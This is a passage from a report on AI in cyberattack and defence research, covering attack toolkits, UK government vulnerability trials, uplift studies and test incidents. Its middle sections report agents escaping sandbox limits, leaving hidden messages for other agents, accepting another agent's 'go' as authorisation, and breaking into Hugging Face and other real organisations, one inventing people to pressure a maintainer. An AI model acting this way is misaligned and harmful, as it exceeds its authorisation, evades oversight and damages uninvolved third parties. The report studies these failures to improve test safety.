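Singer and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Without the general tasks, none of ten language models succeeded on any of ten networks, even though they could still choose from 19 smaller ready-made actions. When the researchers kept the general tasks but had a language model carry them all out instead of ordinary software, the system failed on all three networks they tried. The choice of model mattered much less, since small, cheap models with the toolkit did better than larger ones without it.

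Caldera, a ready-made attack emulation platform, also failed, and often attacked the machine it was running on. The success therefore came from combining the toolkit, which supplied most of the technical skill, with the language model, which could choose a sensible next step on an unfamiliar network.

Singer and colleagues counted a network as a success if the system obtained one valuable item in any of five attempts. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 of the 40 networks, but it obtained everything of value on only nine. The looser measure suits an attacker, who may be satisfied with one stolen database, but a defender who wants to know about every weakness needs the stricter one.

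The networks had no defenders, and all the flaws were already known. In June 2025, Anthropic summarised an early version of the work and said that some of the tools had been designed with these test scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need new tools to threaten real networks.

Part of the result was soon out of date. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the Equifax replica in two of five attempts with only standard tools. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, had stopped without finding its target machines. Sonnet 4.5 immediately recognised the well-known flaw and wrote a working attack without looking it up. In January, Schneier (2026) drew attention to this result in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* and predicted that automatic exploitation would bring a major change in cybersecurity.

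Two successes in five is a good result for an intruder, who needs only one. If each attempt independently had a 40% chance, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Failed attempts have almost no consequences on a network that nobody watches, but on a monitored network each one gives defenders another chance to catch the intruder. Results from undefended networks are therefore weak evidence about well-defended ones. The Equifax replica was also a favourable case, because the flaw is old and well documented. Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks in the follow-up.

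Those limits applied to the models of 2025, and later agents have gone well beyond them. At Singapore's CIDeX 2025 exercise, AI suggested attack paths for the planners to refine. Kong (2026) reports in *Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time* that a year later the defenders faced hundreds of AI agents that could take over a simulated network within hours.

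### Publishing one system and withholding the other

Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code and the practice networks. They told the leading AI companies about their results so that the companies could add safeguards. They argue that security tools usable for both attack and defense have generally helped defenders more than attackers, and that criminals already use language models. Litvak found little evidence for the first claim in the earlier dispute over offensive tools.

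Tung and colleagues withheld their code but published their method, parts of the model's instructions and the questionnaire, and invited researchers who need more to ask them. They argue that AEGIS would be of limited use to an attacker, partly because it needs the network owner's credentials and finds published attacks but does not invent new ones. Even so, they judged that some of its components could become ready-to-use attack tools.

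Anyone can download Incalmo, which starts outside the network as a real intruder would, while the code for AEGIS, which starts with the owner's access, is secret. Withholding that code was still a reasonable precaution. Incalmo draws on a collection of attacks that people have to put together, whereas AEGIS searches for suitable attacks itself. AEGIS as a whole needs credentials, but the part that carries out an attack and deals with errors could be useful to somebody who has none.

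It makes research harder, because outsiders cannot easily check the claim about months and days or try AEGIS on other networks. Tung and colleagues had the same problem. They knew of Singer and colleagues' practice networks but could not use them because the networks were not yet public.

The choice of language model makes the decision about the code more important. AEGIS ran on Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. This suits a military range, which may have to work without an internet connection. It also means no AI company can see what the system is doing or refuse to take part. Singer and colleagues, by contrast, had to leave several OpenAI models out of their study because the company's safeguards stopped the models from carrying out attacks. If somebody rebuilt AEGIS for criminal use, no AI company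 could cut them off by closing their account.

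## Testing live systems: UK government trials and tests that reached outsiders

In 2026 two British government bodies used language models to look for unknown weaknesses in their own systems, and fixed the ones they found. By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and one of those two bodies had reported that models had attacked outsiders during tests.

### A trial on AISI's own cloud platform

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a two-week trial to see whether such models could find mistakes in the set-up of its research platform. The trial, described in AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026), used a staging copy of the platform with the same defences but no real users or data. The team assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, as someone with a stolen account would, and aimed to gain more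 privileges, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

The team tried three methods with several models that AISI doesn't name. In the simplest, a commercial coding agent reviewed the platform's source code. In another, an agent worked on its own inside the staging copy. In the third, which took the most work to set up, a security researcher directed the model, approved each action before it ran and followed the best leads by hand.

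The code review was the easiest test to start but took the most staff time. It produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", and an experienced engineer found that many of these were less serious than their labels indicated or could not be exploited in practice. Some described deliberate design choices, and others did not account for a safeguard elsewhere in the code. AISI does not say how many reports were false alarms, but says that sorting the reports required its most experienced engineers.

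The autonomous agent and the model directed by a researcher both found a serious weakness unknown to AISI. It let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. Exploiting it took a chain of five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Fees came to less than £150 for one model to find the whole chain, and under £1,000 for the entire project. AISI has since fixed this weakness and several others.

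AISI left its defences on, so the trial also tested detection. A basic commercial alerting product raised no alarm at any of the autonomous agent's actions, while a more advanced system flagged some of the more aggressive ones. Choi and colleagues could not have learned this from their emulation experiments because they had turned off security software.

### A month of searching government code

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026, describes a larger pilot. The Centre, a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre and the technology ministry, brought together staff from nine government organisations weekly for a month to search the government's public source code for weaknesses. They did not attack running systems. The Centre does not list the models they used, although one department wrote reusable instructions for Claude.

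Each team built its own tools. One passed the code through six AI stages, each challenging the one before, and a team member then checked every line of the results. Another first ran conventional scanning software, then had models investigate its leads and look for ways to combine them into an attack.

The teams reported 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. Departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had covered them with other safeguards. The most serious included one that would have let an outsider run code in the automated system behind an important government digital service. Departments repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

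The Centre doesn't say how many findings were critical, how many false alarms the teams discarded or how many hours people worked. Those hours could easily cost more than the model fees. If a specialist needed two hours to check each finding, checking all 407 would take 814 hours, or about five months of one person's time. At £50 an hour, that work would cost £40,700, three times the model fees. The Centre warns that agents produce suspected weaknesses far faster than people can check them.

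Because the code was public, an outsider with similar models could have run much the same search at a similar price. The government's advantage was that its staff could then check a suspected weakness against the real service and repair it, but it loses that advantage if they take months to act on the findings.

### Why a repair is better evidence

Repairs make a network harder to break into by closing routes that any attacker might have used, with or without AI. Testers can easily verify a repair by repeating the attack to see whether it now fails, though neither British account describes such a retest. A playbook that runs shows that a machine carried out its steps, and good ratings for an exercise show that participants thought well of it, but neither result makes the network more secure.

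How much a repair is worth depends on what would have happened without it:

harm avoided = chance that an attacker would have used the weakness before somebody else repaired it × harm from that attack.

Suppose one weakness has a 2% chance of leading to a £5 million loss, and 300 minor ones each have a 0.1% chance of leading to a £1,000 loss. Fixing the first avoids an expected loss of £100,000, and fixing the other 300 avoids £300 in total. A count such as 407 is therefore a poor measure of benefit without a breakdown by severity.

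Neither body gave human testers the same time on the same systems. A skilled tester might have found AISI's five-step chain in two weeks, and the engineers' view that routine review would have missed it is only an informed opinion. The Centre could easily have made a partial comparison by reporting how many weaknesses the conventional scanners found before the models were added. Nobody knows what the models missed, either. Planting known weaknesses and counting how many the models found would give an estimate.

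The trials are good evidence that models can find real weaknesses worth repairing for very low fees, but much weaker evidence that models do this better than the alternatives. A convincing comparison would randomly assign similar systems to testers with and without models, give both groups the same number of hours, and count the exploitable weaknesses each group confirmed.

### OpenAI's test and the intrusion at Hugging Face

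An agent that can find a five-step route through a cloud platform may also find routes its operators never meant it to take. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, and reached some of its internal data and credentials. Hugging Face did not know at the time who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models had done it during a test.

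OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to a test of how well the company's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work and had tried to keep the models off the internet, but the models got around that restriction by using previously unknown flaws in supporting software. They then searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test.

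The difficulty of the tasks contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during it. The agents weren't supposed to be in contact, but they had found a way to leave messages for agents working on other tasks, and used it to share discoveries and divide up the work. Most already had the answer they needed, but kept going because they expected stricter grading than OpenAI was using.

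The agents gained administrator control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data. They also got into four accounts on other services and took control of a group of OpenAI's own research machines. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people leading the response to a related security problem on 5 July did not recognize the significance of this. The company had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not running it on this test. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion.

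Hugging Face's staff wanted a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, which was carried out by models with their safeguards turned off. They first tried commercial models, but those models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack material. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what would usually take days.

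### Tests with the internet left open

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The models were working on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises where the aim is to retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises.

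In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's network. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped after concluding that the company was real. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

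AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks in late July, weeks after AISI published its cloud trial. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert and has found no evidence of real harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on somebody being vigilant.

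Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5 (21%), but those runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The tenth was one of 35 runs that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none were among the remaining 44 runs. Anthropic's rate was far lower, at six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But its review covered runs in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it did, and missed some that had internet access. Even at that low rate, a company that did 10,000 test runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one such attack, if the runs were independent.

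AISI identified several causes. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible within its limits, though agents also attacked outsiders in runs with sound instructions. Citing AISI's technical account, the legal news service Out-Law reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

### Mistaken models or reckless ones?

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models had repeatedly written that the systems they were attacking were part of a simulation, as the company had told them. If that were the only cause, correcting the instructions and closing the connection would solve the problem.

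Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, withdrew much of that explanation. It also added a fourth incident, from January, which the July review had missed. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence in front of it. When the evidence made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behavior did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the model's willingness to risk harm to finish a task and its biased reasoning, meaning that it read evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

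When the researchers reran the internal model that had stopped by itself, it kept attacking in most cases, so the original outcome may have been luck.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the AISI incident. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, although Mythos 5 was an especially bad case.

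Newer models are not reliably safer. In Anthropic's reconstruction of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this type in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. All these results come from simulations, where a model that writes "this is simulated" is correct, so they are a rough guide to how models behave towards real targets.

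In these incidents, agents broke into working companies that had given them no description of their networks. This also answers part of the objection that agents in the practice-network experiments had succeeded only where nobody was defending. Anthropic says its models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The research model looked at thousands of targets before it got into one, so the incidents don't show that an agent can break into any chosen company, though many criminals don't mind which company they break into. All the models were also running without the safeguards that ordinary customers face.

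### Rules for running such tests

Professional testers normally begin by getting the system owner's written permission, which lists what they may attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, but the rules do not mention written permission. The omission makes some sense for a simulated network, which the tester controls. A defender who runs an agent against a live system needs written permission from the system's owner and from any other company whose equipment the agent might reach.

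The agent also needs instructions that state what the permission covers. Opus 4.7 treated the real company as a legitimate target because it shared a name with the fictional one and was reachable. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent hesitated over whether it was allowed to proceed, then accepted a "go" from another agent as authorisation. OpenAI is now training models to distrust such instructions. A sensible rule would let only a named person add targets.

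Anthropic asks testers to state which targets and actions are allowed, and to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because the instruction still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network. The second sentence would then be false, and a model might infer from it that everything it reaches is simulated. Testers should also confirm that the task has a solution, since agents that can't find one tend to look for one outside the intended targets.

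Given how Mythos 5 behaved, instructions alone are a weak barrier, so the main protection is isolation. By default, Anthropic's rules let the test environment connect only to the model, and testers must check this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for a way out beforehand, under close supervision. AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

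A test of a live system can't be fully isolated. One compromise, suggested by AISI's cloud trial, is to attack a separate copy with the same settings and defences. The copy must be kept accurate, which takes work, but a mistake during the test doesn't interrupt a live service or expose anybody's data.

Logs are of little use during an attack if nobody reads them until afterwards, so all three organisations now monitor tests as they run. Anthropic's system blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning can fail when that reasoning is wrong. Anthropic found that one set of them would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's incorrect statements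 that its surroundings were simulated. Records of network traffic don't depend on the model's explanation, and unusual traffic first alerted AISI to a problem.

Requiring a person to approve every action is the strictest control, but it is impractical for long tests. At ten seconds each, approving the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's records would take one person about 47 hours. Requiring approval only when an agent contacts a new system, uses a credential it has found or changes something would take much less time. In AISI's cloud trial, the researcher who approved each action found the same serious weakness as the agent that worked alone, so close supervision did not prevent the team's most important finding.

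AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests. Anthropic has also restarted its cyber tests under the new rules. Neither organisation has yet published evidence on how often the new controls stop an agent that would otherwise have reached an outsider.

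## Two experiments on novices with AI help

The agents that attacked outsiders during tests worked without a human partner, so those incidents are poor evidence about uplift. Researchers measure uplift by giving AI to some people, withholding it from others and comparing how far each group gets. Two such experiments, both with models from 2025, seem to disagree. RAND found mostly no statistically significant uplift, while a smaller study found that model-written code helped novices get almost one step further through an attack. Much of the disagreement arises because RAND's main result is based on finished attacks, while the smaller study's is based on steps completed.

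### A trial with 157 participants

AISI commissioned the RAND trial because researchers knew little about how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and RAND published the results in May 2026. The 157 participants were in skill tiers ranging from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. RAND gave a randomly chosen half of them access to AI.

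Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between the groups to AI. If participants chose whether to use AI, those who did might be more skilled or more determined than the rest. Random assignment should make the groups about equal in both respects, apart from chance differences that statistical analysis can allow for.

The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them only as chatbots for advice. The exercises covered working on networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that led participants through a complete attack. Participants had eight hours for the harder exercises, according to Sperisen and colleagues.

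Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. RAND calls this limited evidence that novices gain more, and reports that the estimated gains in finishing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant in any tier.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

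By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Chance could fairly easily have produced a non-significant difference, but the true difference isn't necessarily zero. In a small trial, even a large true effect can fail to reach significance.

Suppose 40 novices have AI and 40 do not, and that 48% of the first group finish an exercise, compared with 30% of the second. These group sizes and rates are invented, but the gain is the 18 points that RAND found. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one trial to the next, is

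√(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 40 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.107, or about 11 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it would run from −3 to +39 points. The interval would include zero, so the result would not be significant. But the interval would also include a gain of 30 points, which would double the novices' success rate.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. In this example it is a little under 40%, so a trial of this size would miss a true 18-point gain more often than detect it. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, would take about 115 novices in each group, and detecting a 5-point gain at that power would take more than 1,000. Showing that novices gain more than technical participants is harder still. With 40 people in each of four groups, the 13-point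 gap between the two gains would have a standard error of about 15 points.

RAND's trial was not unusually small. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who run such studies in several fields and found a median sample of 110 (*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, 2026). Splitting any of these samples by skill level leaves few people in each comparison.

When almost everyone in both groups fails a harder chain, the completion rate doesn't show whether the tool is useless or helps people get halfway. It also can't rule out a small rise in success. If none of 78 people with AI finished a chain, the true completion rate could still be as high as about 4%, which could mean many intrusions if enough people tried. Adding participants would solve these problems only slowly.

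Showing that AI gave no meaningful help requires an equivalence test, like the one Tung and colleagues used for the Singapore exercise. In an uplift study, the test would check whether any increase in successful attacks is below the smallest increase that matters.

### Help with getting started

Novices in the RAND trial gained most on the first questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. It contrasts this with "execution" uplift, where AI would improve performance on every task.

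An invented example shows how two kinds of AI help would look in the data. Of 400 people without AI, 40% answer the first question, and half of those who answer each question also answer the next. One kind of help raises the success rate on the first question by half but has no effect on later questions. The other raises the success rate on every question by a quarter.

| Number who answer | Without AI | Help only at the start | Help at every stage |
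|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 160 | 240 | 200 |
| Question 2 | 80 | 120 | 125 |
| Question 3 | 40 | 60 | 78 |
| Question 4 | 20 | 30 | 49 |

If AI helps only at the start, the assisted group's lead shrinks from 80 people to 10 by the end, even though it always has 1.5 times as many people left. If AI helps at every stage, the early lead is smaller, but more than twice as many people finish as without help. RAND's trial found a clear early gain and an uncertain final one, as one would expect if AI mostly helped people to begin.

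This is hard to prove from success rates on later questions, though. People who passed the first question only because of AI may be weaker than those who would have passed it alone. If they do as well as the others on the second question, AI may still be helping them there.

Helping beginners get started could matter even if it doesn't improve the average attacker's skill, because those who would have given up after an hour might persist long enough to learn. RAND recommends that AI companies focus on not enabling new would-be attackers, and that security teams prepare for more persistent attackers.

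Some of the motivation may come from knowing that one has AI. Researchers can't hide this from participants the way a drug trial hides who gets the real pill, because people would notice a dummy chatbot. Participants with AI may try harder because they expect to succeed, and those without it may give up sooner because they think they are at a disadvantage. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers can treat such expectations either as a distortion or as part of realistic AI use. For predicting crime, the second view makes more sense for the participants with AI, since a real attacker would also know about the chatbot. Discouragement in the control group would be misleading, because somebody working alone at home would not be comparing themselves with a group that has AI.

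### Speed and refusals

Among participants who completed an exercise, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both figures exclude everyone who failed, which makes them hard to interpret even in a large trial.

Suppose three people in the group without AI finish in two, three and four hours, which averages three hours. In an otherwise identical group, AI halves those three times to one, one and a half, and two hours, and enables two weaker people to finish in five and six hours. The average with AI is 3.1 hours, so AI seems to have made no difference to speed, even though three people worked twice as fast. The true gain in speed could therefore be larger than RAND's figures. It could also be smaller, because so few people finished that one or two unusually quick ones would change the average.

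One remedy is to count people who never finish as having taken all the available time. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). On that measure, people with AI succeeded at a cell-growing task about six days sooner than people with only the internet, a statistically significant difference.

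Refusals also affected RAND's results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those people (about 16) needed three or more follow-ups. RAND says the delays made participants less efficient. The trial therefore measured help from models with their safeguards on, and it probably understates what the same people could have done with equally capable models that never refused.

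How much it understates this is unclear. A third randomly chosen group, using the same models without safeguards, would give a direct estimate. Comparing people who met refusals with those who did not would not work, because people who got further into an attack probably asked for more sensitive help, and so might have had both more refusals and more success. Hong and colleagues ran their trial with the software filters that block dangerous requests switched off, but they had no comparison group with the filters on.

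Safeguards can also change during a study. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that one model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. In a trial lasting months, late participants may effectively use a different tool from early ones.

### Almost one step further

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied script kiddies, the security profession's term for low-skilled attackers who look for easy targets. They designed eight tasks that such a person might realistically attempt with few resources. The tasks covered five of ATT&CK's tactics, and experts checked that each step was feasible. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts, some with code written by a language model and some with only the internet.

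Che and colleagues first tested ten models and found that most produced complete, working code. The models rarely refused, even when they recognised the safety concerns in a separate test.

The score for each attempt was the number of steps the person completed. Attempts with model-written code got 0.88 steps further on average, though several people could have gained two steps while others gained none. The 95% confidence interval, 0.16 to 1.71 steps, excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. At the lower end, AI would add about one step for every six attempts, and at the upper end more than one and a half steps per attempt.

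The same data look less certain when one treats each task as a separate small experiment. For each of the eight tasks, Che and colleagues calculated the common-language effect size, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 means that neither group has an advantage. The combined value was 0.59, so the person with the code would do better in about 59 of 100 such pairings, if ties are split evenly.

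The interval for this figure was 0.46 to 0.72. It includes 0.5, so the result is not statistically significant. At one end of the interval, the code would be a slight hindrance, and at the other the person using it would win nearly three pairings in four. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, one can convert the figure into *d*, the difference in standard deviations, as in the Singapore study:

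chance of doing better = Φ(*d* ÷ √2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A chance of 0.59 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.3, usually considered small, and 0.72 to about 0.8, usually considered large.

The two analyses can disagree because the estimate of 0.88 steps uses all 101 attempts together, while the per-task analysis reduces them to eight results, each based on about 13 attempts, and tests whether those results consistently favor one group. Che and colleagues think the second analysis was not significant because there were so few tasks, which is plausible. The group with the code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the tasks were independent and each group were equally likely to do better on each one, the group with the code would do better on seven or more only 3.5% of the time. The tasks weren't fully independent, however,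 since the average person attempted two or three of them.

Among people who did tasks both with and without the code, the weaker ones benefited most. Those below the 60th percentile closed on average 47% of the gap between themselves and the top performers. This agrees with the larger gain for novices in the RAND trial, but part of the 47% may be regression to the mean. People who score badly partly through bad luck usually score better the next time, with or without help. Any analysis that selects people for low scores without AI and then looks at their scores with AI will count some of this improvement as uplift.

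### Finishing an attack and advancing a step

An attack that requires many steps in a row can be nearly impossible for a novice to finish even when AI makes every step easier. Suppose it has ten steps, a failure at any step ends the attempt, and the chance of completing each step is *p*. Then

average number of steps completed = *p* + *p*² + … + *p*¹⁰

chance of finishing = *p*¹⁰.

If AI raises *p* from 60% to 70%, the average person completes 2.3 steps instead of 1.5. That gain of about 0.8 steps is close to the 0.88 that Che and colleagues found. But the chance of finishing rises only from 0.6% to 2.8%. In a trial with 78 people in each group, one would expect about two finishers with AI and one or none without it. Such a trial would detect the difference in steps more than half the time and the difference in finishers almost never.

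In the biology trial, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main series of laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). But when Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They warn that counting only final successes misses partial progress, a serious limitation when few people finish.

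The two cyber experiments also differed in difficulty. Che and colleagues chose tasks to suit novices, while two of RAND's three chains were too hard for nearly everyone. The fairest comparison is with RAND's easiest chain, where novices did gain. The kind of help differed too. Che and colleagues compared people who had model-written code with people who had the internet, whereas RAND's participants had to get what they needed from a conversation with an AI. A beginner may find working code more useful than correct advice about how to write it.

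Both outcomes have drawbacks. Someone who completes eight of ten steps may have stolen nothing, and a count of steps treats a trivial step as equal to the one that stops most people. But partial progress still matters, because an intruder who gets further can return the next day, ask somebody else for help or sell the access to a more skilled criminal. RAND suggests measuring the bottlenecks, where a modest improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks. That would combine the sensitivity of counting steps with some attention to which steps matter. Researchers should choose the outcomes before they see the data, since a study with ten possible outcomes will often produce a statistically significant one by chance.

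### Stand-ins for real attackers

Trials can't recruit criminals, so both experiments used volunteers. Volunteers have a set task and limited hours, while a criminal can spend months, buy tools and abandon a difficult target for an easier one. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that a study is only feasible if they restrict it to particular routes, and one warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on others.

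Skill with AI is another source of error. A person who has never used a chatbot may get little from it in an afternoon and much more after six months. Paskov and colleagues quote a researcher who distinguishes between how well people use today's models now and how well they will use them after years of practice. An AI company deciding whether to release a model cares about both, but a short trial with beginners measures only the first.

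People in the control group may also use AI, because chatbots are much easier to obtain than an experimental drug. In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the computers and the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI for their work. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. If many people in the control group used AI in a less tightly controlled study, the two groups would be more alike and the measured uplift would be smaller.

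The results also depend on the models that people used. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the conversations from the biology trial and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, and that advice from 2026 models was more accurate. Wrong advice had therefore held beginners back as well as their lack of hands-on experience, and better models could remove part of the obstacle. The change has been much faster for cyberattacks. Sperisen and colleagues repeated RAND's exercises and found that agents can now solve all of them by themselves. The trial is still useful because it measured what advice from 2025 chatbots added and showed how hard it is to detect even a large effect.

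### A competition where teams chose to use AI

A hacking competition showed much larger differences. Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, held NeuroGrid from 20 to 23 November 2025, with 36 capture-the-flag challenges in nine subjects and at four levels of difficulty. Teams entered either as human-only teams or as AI teams, in which people supervised agents. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that, among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 87 of 120 AI teams (about 73%) and 441 of 958 human-only teams (46%) solved one or more.

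The report's headline figure is that AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human-only teams. Hack The Box divided the two solve rates for each challenge and averaged the ratios, so that popular challenges would not dominate. This method gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solve. Suppose 60% of AI teams and 40% of human-only teams solve an easy challenge, a ratio of 1.5, while 5% and 1% solve a hard one, a ratio of 5. The average ratio is 3.25, but the average solve rates are 32.5% and 20.5%, a ratio of only 1.6. NeuroGrid's results include a similar ratio, about 1.7, among teams that solved at least one challenge. The AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human-only teams 16%.

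Whichever ratio one uses, the comparison has a problem that no choice of average can fix. Teams decided for themselves whether to enter with AI, and the ones that did may have been better to begin with. The observed difference is the sum of two parts:

observed difference = effect of AI on the teams that used it + difference those teams would have shown without AI.

The gap between 27% and 16% is 11 points. If the AI teams would have solved 24% without AI, AI added three points and self-selection accounted for the other eight. If they would have solved only 12%, AI added 15 points. The competition results don't show which case is true, because nobody observed the AI teams working without AI. Random assignment makes the effect of self-selection zero on average, so the RAND trial is better evidence about cause and effect despite having far fewer participants.

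Stronger teams may have been more likely to choose AI. Setting up an agent for a competition takes technical knowledge and effort, whereas more than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, and some of those had probably entered casually. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reported on a later Hack The Box event in which 54 teams had accounts for AI agents, including 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100. Using agents may have raised these teams' ranks, but Pogorelec notes that Hack The Box does not claim this and attributes the pattern to the best teams already using AI in their work.

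Hack The Box also reports that AI's advantage narrows with skill, from 3.2 times across all teams to 1.69 times among the top 5%. This resembles the larger gains for novices in the two experiments, but it is weak support because the company sorted teams by their rank in the same competition. If it ranked all teams together, the gap had to narrow, because teams with similar ranks did about equally well whether or not they used AI. If it ranked teams with and without AI separately, the top 5% contained only six AI teams.

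The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box treats this as a sign that the best people still had an edge on the hardest problems. But human-only teams outnumbered AI teams by about eight to one, so a human-only team would have won about 89% of the time even if the two groups had been equally good. The three challenges that no AI team solved are better evidence of a limit.

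The speed figures cover only teams that solved a challenge, so they have the same weakness as RAND's. Hack The Box found that AI teams were about four times as fast among the top 5% and 43% faster overall. But in press coverage of the same competition, Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the AI teams as marginally slower on average, and Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, says lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower because they often got stuck in unproductive loops. Hack The Box's own report is the better source, but the conflict is a reason not to rely on its overall figure.

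Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid the largest controlled comparison of its kind. All teams faced the same challenges within the same 72 hours, but the company did not control which teams used AI. At a future event, it could invite teams that want to use agents and randomly choose which challenges each team may use them on. Each team's results with agents could then be compared with its own results without them, and with hundreds of teams the estimate would be far more precise than that from either experiment on novices.

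## Tests of AI agents and the risk estimates built on them

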